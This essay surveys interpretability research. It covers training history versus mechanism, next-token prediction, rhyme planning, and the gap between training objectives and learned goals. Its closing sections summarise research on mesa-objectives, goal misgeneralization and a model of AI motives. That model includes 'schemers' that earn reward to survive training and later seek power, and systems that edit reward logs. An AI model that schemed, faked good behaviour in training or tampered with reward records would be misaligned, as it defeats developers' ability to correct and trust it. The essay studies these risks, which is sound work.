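The common description also doesn't explain why training leads some networks to use fewer frequencies than others. In a network with one layer of neurons and no adjustable embedding (the weights that turn each input number into a list of numbers), the neurons together learn every available frequency, about half as many as the modulus. When McCracken and colleagues added an adjustable embedding or a second layer, the networks learned only a handful of frequencies. The researchers can show that a handful is enough to separate the correct answer from the others, but they do not know why training produces so few after either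 change.

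## Whether a mechanism can be understood without its training history

Biologists can understand the warbler's physiology without knowing its evolutionary history, and Nanda and colleagues studied a finished network to work out how it does modular addition. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models train, thinks this approach is often unreliable. In *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), an essay in the magazine *The Gradient*, she argues that if we ignore how a system develops, we can hardly tell "a pleasing story from a useful analysis".

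Saphra opens with the example of the cuckoo. For centuries, Europeans thought that a bird raising a cuckoo's chick was showing Christian hospitality. Once we consider how cuckoos evolved to lay their eggs in other birds' nests, the host looks more like a dupe. Saphra calls explanations like hospitality "just-so stories". A researcher can produce one by finding a regular pattern in a trained network and assuming that the network relies on it. The obvious test is to delete the pattern and see whether the network fails, but it may fail only because the deletion creates internal activity unlike any that occurred in training.

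Saphra takes from biology four possibilities that are easy to miss in a finished network:

- **Vestigial features** have lost their original use, like the human tailbone.
- **Dependent features** can form only after something else has formed, as a complex eye requires light-sensitive cells.
- **Competing features** develop at each other's expense. An animal with a keen sense of smell may lose sharp vision.
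- **Side effects** come out of training without affecting what the network does, as much junk DNA has no effect on the body.

She also concedes that some claims need no history, for example that a certain neuron is active when a text has a certain property, and that establishing causes takes interventions, not just watching a network train. She adds that many organs had an obvious purpose even to ancient people: "eyes see, hearts pump blood, and brains are refrigerators". The last example is a joke about Aristotle's belief that the brain cooled the blood, which shows that a purpose can seem obvious and still be wrong.

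### Classifiers that differ only by chance

Saphra's main example comes from her own research. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) compared many copies of the language model BERT, each trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the examples.

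"The cat was scared by the dog" follows from "The dog scared the cat", but "The dog was scared by the cat" does not. The copies did about equally well on ordinary test sentences, yet some tended to accept any second sentence that reused the words of the first. To compare two copies A and B, Juneja and colleagues mixed their weights,

θ = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

and measured the loss as α went from 0 to 1. The loss stayed low between copies that used the same strategy. Between copies with different strategies it rose and then fell again, as if a ridge separated two valleys.

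The team suspected that training runs became trapped in one valley or the other. But the finished copies were also consistent with some runs simply being slower and needing more training to leave the worse valley. Checkpoints from runs on a related task, recognizing duplicate questions, helped to decide between these explanations. Copies near the centre of a cluster moved further into it, while some near the edge of the worse cluster moved towards the better one.

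The team needed checkpoints because the claim was about training. Tests on finished copies had already shown which strategy each one used. The example therefore supports using training history to explain why training produced a strategy, but it provides little evidence on whether explaining how the strategy works also requires that history.

### Suppressing syntactic attention

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, addressed that question more directly by interfering with training. They trained BERT networks from scratch to predict hidden tokens, which make up 15 per cent of the tokens in a text. The attention step has several parts called heads, each of which passes information between certain words. In trained BERT networks, some heads concentrate on words with a grammatical link, such as a verb and its object. This is called **syntactic attention**, and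 the network plausibly relies on it for grammar.

The evidence from fully trained networks was mixed. Deleting attention heads that specialize in syntax did more damage than deleting other heads. But when Chen and colleagues compared 25 BERT networks trained from different seeds, the ones with more syntactic attention were no better at grammar.

During ordinary training, syntactic attention appeared abruptly somewhere between 20,000 and 30,000 steps, and scores on a grammar test jumped soon afterwards. The test consists of pairs of sentences such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". A network passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

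The order of events suggests that the grammar depended on the attention, but something else could have produced both. Chen and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss:

L = L_prediction + λS

Here *S* measures how strongly the heads link grammatically related words. A positive λ penalizes syntactic attention and so suppresses it, while a negative λ promotes it. They trained three networks in each condition, with these average results:

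| Syntactic attention | Prediction loss, 100,000 steps | Grammar score, 100,000 steps | Prediction loss, 300,000 steps | Grammar score, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

Suppressing syntactic attention throughout training lowered the grammar score, which is much better evidence that the score depends on syntactic attention than the order of events is. Promoting syntactic attention made prediction worse without clearly improving grammar.

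Syntactic attention also competed with another strategy. When it was suppressed, the loss dropped sharply at about 6,000 steps, earlier than usual, apparently because the network learned to use more distant words. Suppression for only 3,000 steps gave a small advantage at 100,000 steps, which had disappeared by 300,000. Networks turned out worst when the researchers stopped the suppression during the early drop. After long suppression, the usual surge of syntactic attention never occurred.

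Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for developing grammatical ability. But a network penalized for syntactic attention throughout training also lacks it at the end, so its low grammar score could mean that the network needs this attention to learn grammar, to use grammar, or both. Suppressing syntactic attention only after the grammar score had risen would help to separate these possibilities. Some mechanisms do seem to be needed for learning but not afterwards. Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Ranadive and others in which neurons that respond selectively to one class of input were necessary only early in training, and they infer that such neurons end up vestigial.

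### Parts that change their role

Most research still starts from the finished network. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that interpretability has generally described which mechanisms networks learned, leaving much to study about how and why they form. Studies that follow networks through training have found parts whose contribution changes over time.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines how a model with 160 million weights continues sentences such as "After Anna and Ben went to the shop, Ben gave a book to", where the correct next word is "Anna". At an early stage of training, the model favoured the repeated name by an average of 0.75 in its scores. By the end, it favoured the correct name by 3.79. The researchers replaced the model's internal activity at the second mention of the repeated name. At the early stage, this helped the correct name enough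 to reverse the average preference, but after training it hurt the correct name. Because they replaced all the activity at that position, they could not tell which piece of information had changed its effect.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) follows the circuit for this kind of sentence through the training of OLMo-2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. Until the end of the main training stage, the circuit scored 50 to 70 per cent on a measure of how much performance depends on it. After a short final stage on selected text, it scored 9 to 13 per cent. The circuit may have become partly vestigial, or the network may have acquired another way of doing the task. Training history can therefore mislead as well as inform, since a researcher who relied on earlier checkpoints would have overestimated how much the finished model depends on this circuit.

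In a smaller network, training history helps to explain a feature that otherwise looks pointless. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues trained a network with two attention layers to label handwritten characters in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025). Each input contained two labelled images and an unlabelled third from the same class as one of them. At first the network mostly matched the third image to the labelled one in its class and copied that label. Later it relied on its weights to determine the image's label, and used attention to find that label in the input.

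The later strategy needs only one layer, and Singh and colleagues trained a one-layer network that used it. But the two-layer network depended on both of its layers. Blocking either of two routes by which the first layer influenced the second cut accuracy from 98.7 per cent to below 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Checkpoints suggest a reason. The second layer, which copies a label to the output, changed little after it formed, while the first layer switched from serving one strategy to serving the other. The two strategies thus shared the second layer but competed for the first. Sharing also helped the earlier strategy form. On data that only this strategy could solve, a new network learned slowly, but one given the finished second layer learned fast. However, networks trained only for the later strategy also went through a period in which their second layer could support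 the earlier one, so the later strategy may build this layer by itself rather than inherit it.

A feature's age may also indicate how much depends on it. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) studied two Pythia models, which have public checkpoints from throughout training. They split each model's activity into features that respond to particular inputs, and identified 51 in the smaller model that had persisted through most of training. Removing these together raised the loss by 0.90, while removing 49 features with a similar position in the finished network but a shorter history raised it by 0.57. The margins of error for these two figures overlap, but the gap was clearer in the larger model, where the increases were 0.52 and 0.14.

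Stecher and colleagues write that a snapshot is not enough to distinguish the two kinds of feature. However, their removal experiment used the finished network, so the difference was detectable there. The training history gave them a reason to remove those particular features together.

Sometimes the details of training barely affect the finished mechanism. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) estimated which training texts contributed most to the formation of induction heads. These heads copy what followed an earlier occurrence of a word, so if "Mayr" followed the first "Ernst" in a text, they lead the model to predict "Mayr" after the second. Deleting the most influential texts, up to a tenth of the total, delayed the heads, and duplicating those texts made the heads form sooner. Random changes of the same size had neither effect. But the heads eventually reached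 similar strength in every case, so a researcher who saw only the finished heads could not easily tell which history had produced them, and would not need to know to explain what they do.

### The same weights with a different past

There is a simple argument that training history cannot matter to how a network runs, because the weights and the input alone determine the output scores. If a programmer typed the final weight into the one-weight network described earlier, it would give the same output as the trained network for every input. Philosophers have to imagine the equivalent case for animals, a creature that comes into existence without ancestors, but a programmer can run the experiment on a network in a few seconds.

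Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that a network is "entirely defined by its low-level facts" and that the reason for a prediction lies in its internal mechanisms. This is right about causes, because training affects a network's output only through the weights it produces.

But as Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress, we can know every weight and still not understand the network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, for example, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to try every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. Most of these were incompatible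 with one another by the standards researchers commonly use. Méloux and colleagues discuss stricter standards as a remedy but did not test whether checkpoints would narrow the choice. Checkpoints might help, but interpreting each one would raise the same problem.

In *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*, Elber-Dorozko explains how a mechanism's history can help us understand it without being a hidden cause. Neuroscientists commonly train a network on a task, find that its activity correlates with activity in a brain, and conclude that the brain performs the task in a similar way. To criticize this practice, Elber-Dorozko imagines a scientist who sees a lightbulb for the first time, notices that it gives off heat, and models it as a radiator. The model does well by this method because both objects warm up when connected to electricity, but it misses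 that the bulb produces heat through a mechanism designed to produce light.

Knowing what the bulb was for would give the scientist a good reason to doubt the radiator model. But she could also open the bulb, trace the current through the thin wire inside and find out how it heats up, without ever learning that anyone wanted light. The bulb's history would still explain something else, which is why an object that gives off heat has a thin wire sealed in glass.

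Elber-Dorozko accepts that two systems with different histories can work in the same way, and treats history as evidence about a mechanism, alongside measurements of its activity and behaviour. I think this is the right way to settle the dispute over networks. Mayr's separation holds because history does not explain how a finished network turns an input into an output, though it helps explain why the network has that mechanism. History can also be evidence about how the mechanism works, since researchers cannot simply read this off the weights. Programmers use the revision history of unfamiliar code in the same way. Old versions do not affect what the program does now, but programmers can often learn from them what a strange line is for.

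Chen and colleagues raise the possibility that a vestigial part of a network produces information that another part cancels. Suppose one part adds 5 to a score, as a remnant of a strategy that no longer affects the output, and a second part subtracts 5. Deleting only the first part lowers the score by 5, which makes that part look important, but deleting both changes nothing. If training checkpoints showed the second part forming just as the old strategy faded, a researcher would have a reason to try deleting both. The evidence that the pair does nothing would then come from deleting them in the finished network.

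## Confusing the training objective with the computation

Because large language models are pretrained to predict the next token, many people infer that such a model is "just a next-token predictor", and that when it seems to do arithmetic or give advice it is really doing something much simpler. They are drawing a conclusion about a proximate cause (how the network's weights work) from an ultimate cause (why the network has those weights).

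The argument is better than its dismissive tone suggests. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, reject it but quote a careful version from Murray Shanahan, who calls next-token prediction an "engineering fact" about what these models do. Each forward pass produces only a probability for every token. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until it has a whole essay. Pretraining adjusted every weight to improve those probabilities, so any ability the network has at the end of pretraining came from getting better at prediction. Shanahan still thinks next-token prediction is enough to solve reasoning problems a model has never seen.

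"Predicts the next token" describes a network's output and how training scored it, but not how the network gets from input to output, so these facts don't support the word "just". The simplest predictor is a table of how often each word follows each other word. It achieves the lowest loss possible for a predictor that sees only one previous word, and it does nothing except look up common continuations. A transformer can have the same training objective and a completely different mechanism. The networks that learned modular addition used sines and cosines, although they were trained only to give the right answer.

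A narrow output also does not limit what a larger system can do with it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) gives the example of GeneGPT, which lets a language model write queries to genetic databases and read the results. GeneGPT scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

Grzankowski and colleagues offer a different reply, based on later training. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started refining it for children. Similarly, companies train language models further to give answers that people find useful, so the models are no longer only predictors. This is a reasonable argument about what a model is for, but it doesn't explain how the model works. It also implies that a model that has only been pretrained is "just" a predictor.

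### Levels of optimization

Scott Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, argues that the claim that an AI is "just" a next-token predictor confuses levels of optimization. Natural selection built the human brain by favouring ancestors who survived and reproduced. But someone doing a sum is thinking about the sum, not about reproduction or how good grades might eventually lead to it. In the same way, next-token prediction can shape a network without appearing in the steps the network carries out.

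Alexander concedes that the analogy is slightly inexact. He compares evolution to the companies that design AI systems, and next-token prediction to learning within a lifetime. He explains that learning by predictive coding, the theory that a brain learns by predicting its sensory input and correcting its errors. A child would then learn addition partly by predicting what the teacher says after "three plus three is". This version is a closer match, but it depends on a theory of the brain, whereas the version about reproduction needs only natural selection.

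Either version shows that the inference is invalid, because a process can select for one outcome and produce a mechanism whose steps don't refer to it. But an analogy with brains can't show that language models contain such mechanisms, since optimizing prediction can also produce a table of word pairs.

Alexander also goes further than the analogy allows when he writes that the thought processes inside AIs look like "good, normal thinking", such as carrying the one. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, traces how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum as near 92, another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described carrying the one.

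The component that handles "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in some academic citations. For volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model used it to predict the publication year, 1995, from the volume number and the journal's founding date. When the researchers replaced it with the component for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed to 1998. Here the model predicted the next token *by* adding, so it makes little sense to ask whether it was really adding or only predicting.

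### How a model decides where to break a line

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width, so a model that predicts such text has to predict where each line ends. A line break is itself a token, which makes this a next-token task in the most literal sense. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does it. The network receives each token as a number, with no label giving its length in characters. It nevertheless goes through something like these steps:

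1. It estimates how many characters the current line already contains, using the lengths of its tokens.
2. It estimates the maximum width from the earlier lines.
3. It compares the two to find how much room is left.
4. It compares the remaining room with the length of the word it is about to predict.

In the main example, the lines are 50 characters wide and the current one has reached 42, which leaves 8 characters. The likely next word is "aluminum", which takes up 10 with the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model predicts a line break.

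The network stores the character count as a position on a twisted curve, most of which fits into six dimensions, rather than as a single quantity that grows along the line. Some attention heads in effect rotate this curve against a similar curve for the line width, so that the two match when the line is nearly full. Several heads do this at different offsets, and together they locate the end of the line more precisely than one head could.

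Gurnee and colleagues tested this account in two ways. When they deleted the part of the network's activity that carries the count, the loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. When they replaced the pattern for 42 characters with the average pattern for other counts, this changed whether the model predicted a line break. As with modular addition, the replacement is stronger evidence than the deletion.

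The researchers could also make the model miscount. In files that list changes to computer code, the characters "@@" mark a place where it can make sense to start counting. When the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary prose without changing the line's length, some of the counting heads responded to it, and the insertion disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. The heads' response to "@@" explains how the mistake happens, and the use of "@@" in the training text suggests why they respond to it.

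The curves may not be a general method of counting. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for them in three smaller open models on four other tasks, including tracking indentation and the depth of nested brackets. They found similar curves where the model could compute the quantity locally from the tokens' identities, but less orderly representations where it had to combine information from different positions or extract meaning.

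### Rhymes chosen in advance

When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. This suggests that the model selected possible rhymes before writing the line, whereas the researchers had expected it to improvise the line and look for a rhyme at the end.

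When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". They then activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 poems. In 70 per cent of cases the next line ended with the chosen word, and often led up to it sensibly. For example, after a first line about moonlight, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". When they tried the intervention at different positions in the carrot poem, it worked only at the line break.

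This is good evidence that the model sometimes plans, in the limited sense that it represents a later word and uses it to choose earlier ones. It is less clear how often the model does this. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools trace an approximate copy of the network, and they got satisfying insight from these tools on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

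Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, used a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They averaged a model's activity at the end of lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to the activity at a single token at the end of a new first line. This changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. In another test, they deleted the first line and the final rhyming word, and let the model complete what was left. Every model returned to the original rhyme more often than expected by chance, so the models had already been choosing words that led to it. Some were base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, so planning does not require that training.

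In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui reached a more cautious conclusion. In three model families they could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information. The two studies may be compatible, because Maar and colleagues intervened at whichever position worked best, including the last word of the first line. Changing the activity there might alter the sound the model later matches rather than a plan it has already made. Their deletion test still suggests preparation, but it does not show where or how early the smaller models choose a rhyme.

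It may seem odd that training on the next token should produce any planning at all. One of the Anthropic researchers gave a small example in an online discussion, *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. Asked what to call someone who studies the stars, Claude answers "An astronomer". To choose "An" over "A", it needs information about the word after that. In symbols,

P("An") = Σ P("An" followed by *w*)

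where the sum runs over every word *w* that could come next. If 90 per cent of answers were "An astronomer" and 10 per cent "A stargazer", the ideal probability for "An" would be 0.9. The correct probability for the next token thus depends on what is likely to come later, and training rewards a network for working that out.

### What the objective does predict

The training objective is still informative even if we reject the "just" claim. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used it to predict mistakes. They reasoned that models trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability ought to be irrelevant.

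One such task was rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Shifting the letters back decodes any message equally well. Yet GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence and only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely string of words.

McCoy and colleagues derived the prediction from Bayes' rule:

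P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how common that answer is in general. If the model decoded the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer and the second would not matter. Suppose instead that it gives the correct answer a fit of 0.9 and a wrong one a fit of 0.1. If the wrong answer is 20 times as common, its product is larger (0.1 × 20 = 2.0, compared with 0.9 × 1 = 0.9), and the model outputs it.

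McCoy and colleagues say in a footnote that language models should behave as if they computed these two factors, not that they actually compute them. Elsewhere they are less careful, and recommend viewing a model that does mathematics as a "statistical next-word prediction system being used to solve math problems". Their experiments support what they predicted about errors, but don't show that next-word prediction describes the mechanism better than arithmetic does.

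In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. It did much better than earlier models on many tasks but still showed the same pattern. On the cipher task, its accuracy rose from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. Sometimes the pattern showed only in how much the model reasoned. It formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words, but used far more tokens for the second letters, which is the rarer task. They conclude that a full analysis has to consider every kind of training a model has had.

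These figures come from old models, but more recent work finds related effects. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave small open models random letters and asked which shift had produced them. The letters gave no reason to choose one shift over another, but each model preferred some of the 26 shifts, and these preferences differed between models. The shared objective can't explain those differences.

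*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) describes a more direct test. Some opening words lead a base model to reason through a problem, apparently because similar words introduce reasoning in its training data. When the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" in the text for a later stage of training, the accuracy of answers that opened with "Chicken" rose from 2.4 to 37.2 per cent on a set of mathematics problems. This shows that the training text helped to give the word its effect, but not what the network computes after the word appears.

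### From hypothesis to mechanism

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, treat the training objective as the natural place to start because people wrote it down, whereas nobody designed the resulting mechanism. They use three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed for studying any system that processes information. Line breaking illustrates all three:

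| Level | Question | Line breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem is there to solve, and what is the ideal solution? | Give a line break the right probability |
| Algorithmic | What representations and steps approximate the solution? | Estimate the room left and compare it with the next word |
| Implementation | What physically carries out those steps? | Attention heads that rotate curves in the network's activity |

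The computational level is not the same as an ultimate cause. It describes a problem and its ideal solution, and it would apply equally well to a network whose weights a programmer had typed in. The training objective matters in both ways, since it defines a problem and also drove the changes to the weights. (Whether a network trained on a reward comes to pursue that reward is a further question.)

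Knowing the problem a network was trained to solve narrows down the possible mechanisms but doesn't identify the one it uses. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about the rules of grammar and logic. Language models learn from text that largely follows these rules, so the rules help define what the models have to predict. A network might implement the rules directly or use a process that looks nothing like them, and Griffiths and colleagues expect the actual mechanism to be somewhere in between.

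Ku and colleagues recommend comparing a model with the ideal solution and using any differences as clues to its mechanism. In line breaking, for example, suppose "aluminum" has a probability of 0.6 as the next word but is too long for the line, while shorter words that fit share the remaining 0.4. An ideal predictor would move the whole 0.6 to the line break and leave the other words' probabilities unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues looked for this by comparing Claude 3.5 Haiku's predictions at the end of a line with its predictions for the same text without line breaks. They found quite different probabilities and concluded that the model does not seem to redistribute probability this way.

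## Confusing the training objective with the network's goals

People can also mistakenly infer that a network has an outcome as its goal because training rewarded that outcome. Calling a network "just a next-token predictor" leaves the same gap in the reasoning. The reward is part of the history that produced the weights, but a goal would have to be part of how the trained network works. A **learned goal** is an outcome that a trained network represents and selects its actions to bring about. A network can earn a high reward without any learned goal, or with one that differs from what training rewarded.

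### Fitness and what organisms want

Yudkowsky made the biological version of this point in a 2007 essay, "Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers". In one of his examples, sugar and fat were scarce and valuable to our ancestors, so selection favoured people who enjoyed the taste of them. People still enjoy them even where overeating is a greater danger than eating too little. Someone who reaches for a biscuit is carrying out an adaptation, not calculating how eating it will affect how many descendants she has.

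Calling fitness the target of natural selection is also misleading, because fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait. Peppered moths rest on tree trunks, where birds hunt them. Suppose that soot has darkened the trees and every moth has 300 offspring. If 1 per cent of pale offspring and 1.33 per cent of dark offspring survive to breed, pale moths have a fitness of 3 and dark moths a fitness of 4. If the two types start in equal numbers and breed true, dark moths make up 88 per cent of the population after seven generations. The birds selected for dark wings, and the fitness values measure how strongly. When the air became cleaner, selection favoured pale wings again. The favoured colour had the higher fitness in both periods by definition.

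On this view, selection favoured specific goals, such as having sex and caring for one's children, and most people still have them. It never favoured the goal of maximizing fitness, so people never acquired that goal. Contraception is therefore a less dramatic break with our evolutionary past than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. People limited family size long before modern contraceptives, and foragers tended to have fewer children than farmers.

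A network may not adopt its training objective as a goal, even though developers can hold an objective fixed in a way that nature does not. If pursuing any of several goals would earn the same reward, the objective alone doesn't determine which one the network adopts.

### Objectives inside a network

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) introduced the terms **base objective**, for the training objective, and **mesa-objective**, for an objective that the trained network itself optimizes. A network counts as an optimizer under the paper's definition if it searches through possible outputs or plans for one that scores well by an objective represented inside it. Developers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever training happened to produce.

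"Risks from Learned Optimization" warns against assuming that anything that does its job well is an optimizer. A bottle cap is designed to keep water in a bottle, but it does not search for ways to do so. Similarly, a network may reliably bring about an outcome that it does not represent.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, makes a related argument in "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022). In the simple reinforcement learning update given earlier, the reward only scales the change to the weights, and the network does not receive it as an input while producing its output. A high reward strengthens whatever computations led to that output, even if they had nothing to do with reward. Turner describes reward as chiselling patterns of thought into a network. One of his examples is a robot with a circuit that detects rubbish near the centre of its view and triggers a grabbing movement.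 If grabbing rubbish earns reward, training strengthens that circuit. The robot can become an excellent cleaner without representing reward or a clean room.

### The CoinRun agent

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on randomly generated levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin elsewhere. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

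Training had not corrected this because heading for the coin and heading for the right-hand end earned the same reward. On 1,000 levels with the coin at the end, a flawless player of either kind collects 1,000 coins. If the coin were elsewhere on 100 of those levels, and the player that heads for the end ran into it by accident on half of them, that player would collect 950 coins, and training could improve its score by making it respond to the coin.

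The experiment shows that the agents had not learned to pursue the coin wherever it was, but it doesn't establish that reaching the end was their goal. They might have represented the end of the level as a destination, or only had a habit of moving right whenever the way was clear. A level that ended on the left would help distinguish these possibilities.

An agent's apparent goal can also change during training while the objective stays the same. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes an agent that had to take the shortest path to a piece of cheese. In about a third of the episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the other episodes it was equally likely to be anywhere. At first, the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Later it reliably headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it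 could. In the last phase it went straight to the cheese. Someone who knew only the objective would have said that the agent was seeking the cheese in all three phases.

Knowing more of an agent's training history may help predict its behaviour better. To predict from training history how agents would behave in new environments, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of one or more tasks and tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. Salient features of the environment were important to their predictions.

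### How reward can become a goal

A network can come to pursue reward even though reward acts on its weights from outside. Ruling this out is the opposite mistake to assuming that the training objective must be the network's goal. An ultimate cause helps produce a mechanism, and that mechanism may also represent the cause. A warbler has no idea of natural selection, but a biologist does, and she could decide to have as many descendants as possible.

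Although a reward comes after the behavior it scores, a network's belief about that reward can be a proximate cause of the behavior. Next winter's food shortage cannot make a warbler leave in August, but a person who expects a hard winter may book a flight south because of that expectation, which she already has. Language models have plenty of material from which to form beliefs about reward. Their pretraining text includes descriptions of reinforcement learning, and a programming task often makes it obvious that automatic tests will score the answer.

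Turner's argument is compatible with this. Reward does not have to become a network's goal, but if a network sometimes reasons about what will score well and that reasoning leads to reward, the same update strengthens the reasoning.

### Several motives for the same behaviour

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, described the motivations that training could produce. They start from cognitive patterns, which are computations inside an AI system that influence its actions. Training favours a pattern to the extent that the pattern causes behaviour that makes training keep or strengthen it. To predict which patterns will survive, they diagram the consequences of the system's actions and trace which of them lead to a pattern having influence after training.

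For example, suppose a system learns to program and its reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from another model. A system that wanted only to write correct code would not earn the highest possible reward if some of the tests were wrong. The developers' intended motive is then at a disadvantage. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three groups of motives that could earn the maximum:

- **Fitness-seekers** pursue reward, or something closely tied to being selected. Reward-seekers belong to this group, as do influence-seekers, which want to keep their influence on the system's behaviour.
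- **Schemers** want something that they can get only after training, such as power in the distant future, and earn reward in order to survive until then.
- **Kludges** are collections of narrower motives and habits, such as passing tests when there are tests and pleasing the user when there is a user. Together these cover every situation in training.

The three can behave identically in training, but their behaviour may differ elsewhere:

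| Motive | Offered a high reward for harmful behaviour that developers would then train away | After training, with a chance to gain long-term power |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | Takes the reward | Depends on whether power would bring reward |
| Influence-seeker | Declines, to protect its influence | Probably keeps doing whatever preserves its influence |
| Schemer | Probably declines, to survive until deployment | Tries to gain power |
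| Kludge | Depends on which habits the offer triggers | Depends on its particular motives |

Some motives lead to reward only if the system has no easier way to satisfy them. Suppose a system is motivated to raise the reward number stored in a log file. If it can do this only by passing tests, training will strengthen the motive. But if it can edit the log without affecting the reward used in training, satisfying the motive that way won't strengthen it.

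Selection does not distinguish between motives that earn the same reward, so the outcome also depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors. A single general motive may be simpler to represent than a long list of habits, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers. There are many more possible long-term goals than ways of being a fitness-seeker, which favours schemers. Habits need less reasoning, which favours kludges. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward is a simple goal and that pursuing it requires no reasoning about how it serves some further end. Nobody knows how much weight each of these considerations deserves. Pretraining also matters. Many current models finish reinforcement learning without trying some of the cheats that would have raised their reward, so training could not strengthen them.

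Mallen and Shlegeris use "motivation" to mean a convenient description of how a system's outputs depend on its inputs. They do not claim that the network contains a part corresponding to the motive. Their model therefore predicts which behaviour training will favour, but identifying a learned goal requires further evidence about the network's mechanism.

The simplest form of the model also leaves out developers who test a system and change the training if they dislike what they find, a complication that Mallen and Shlegeris discuss separately. The model does not cover reflection, which might lead a system to revise its own motives and could matter more than selection. It also does not cover motives that spread between systems after training, as human motives spread through culture.

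### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning can make a trait more common even if the grader never checks for it. Suppose a model writes correct, commented code 40 per cent of the time and correct, uncommented code 10 per cent of the time. Another 20 per cent of its answers are wrong and commented, and the remaining 30 per cent are wrong and uncommented. The reward *R* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let *z* be 1 if the answer has comments and 0 if it doesn't. If training made each answer more common in proportion to its reward, the share of commented answers would change by

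Δ*z̄* = Cov(*R*, *z*) / *R̄*

where the bars indicate averages and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when comments and reward tend to occur together. This is a simple form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe selection. Here the covariance is 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.1 and the average reward is 0.5, so the share of commented answers rises by 0.2, from 60 to 80 per cent. The grader looked only at correctness.

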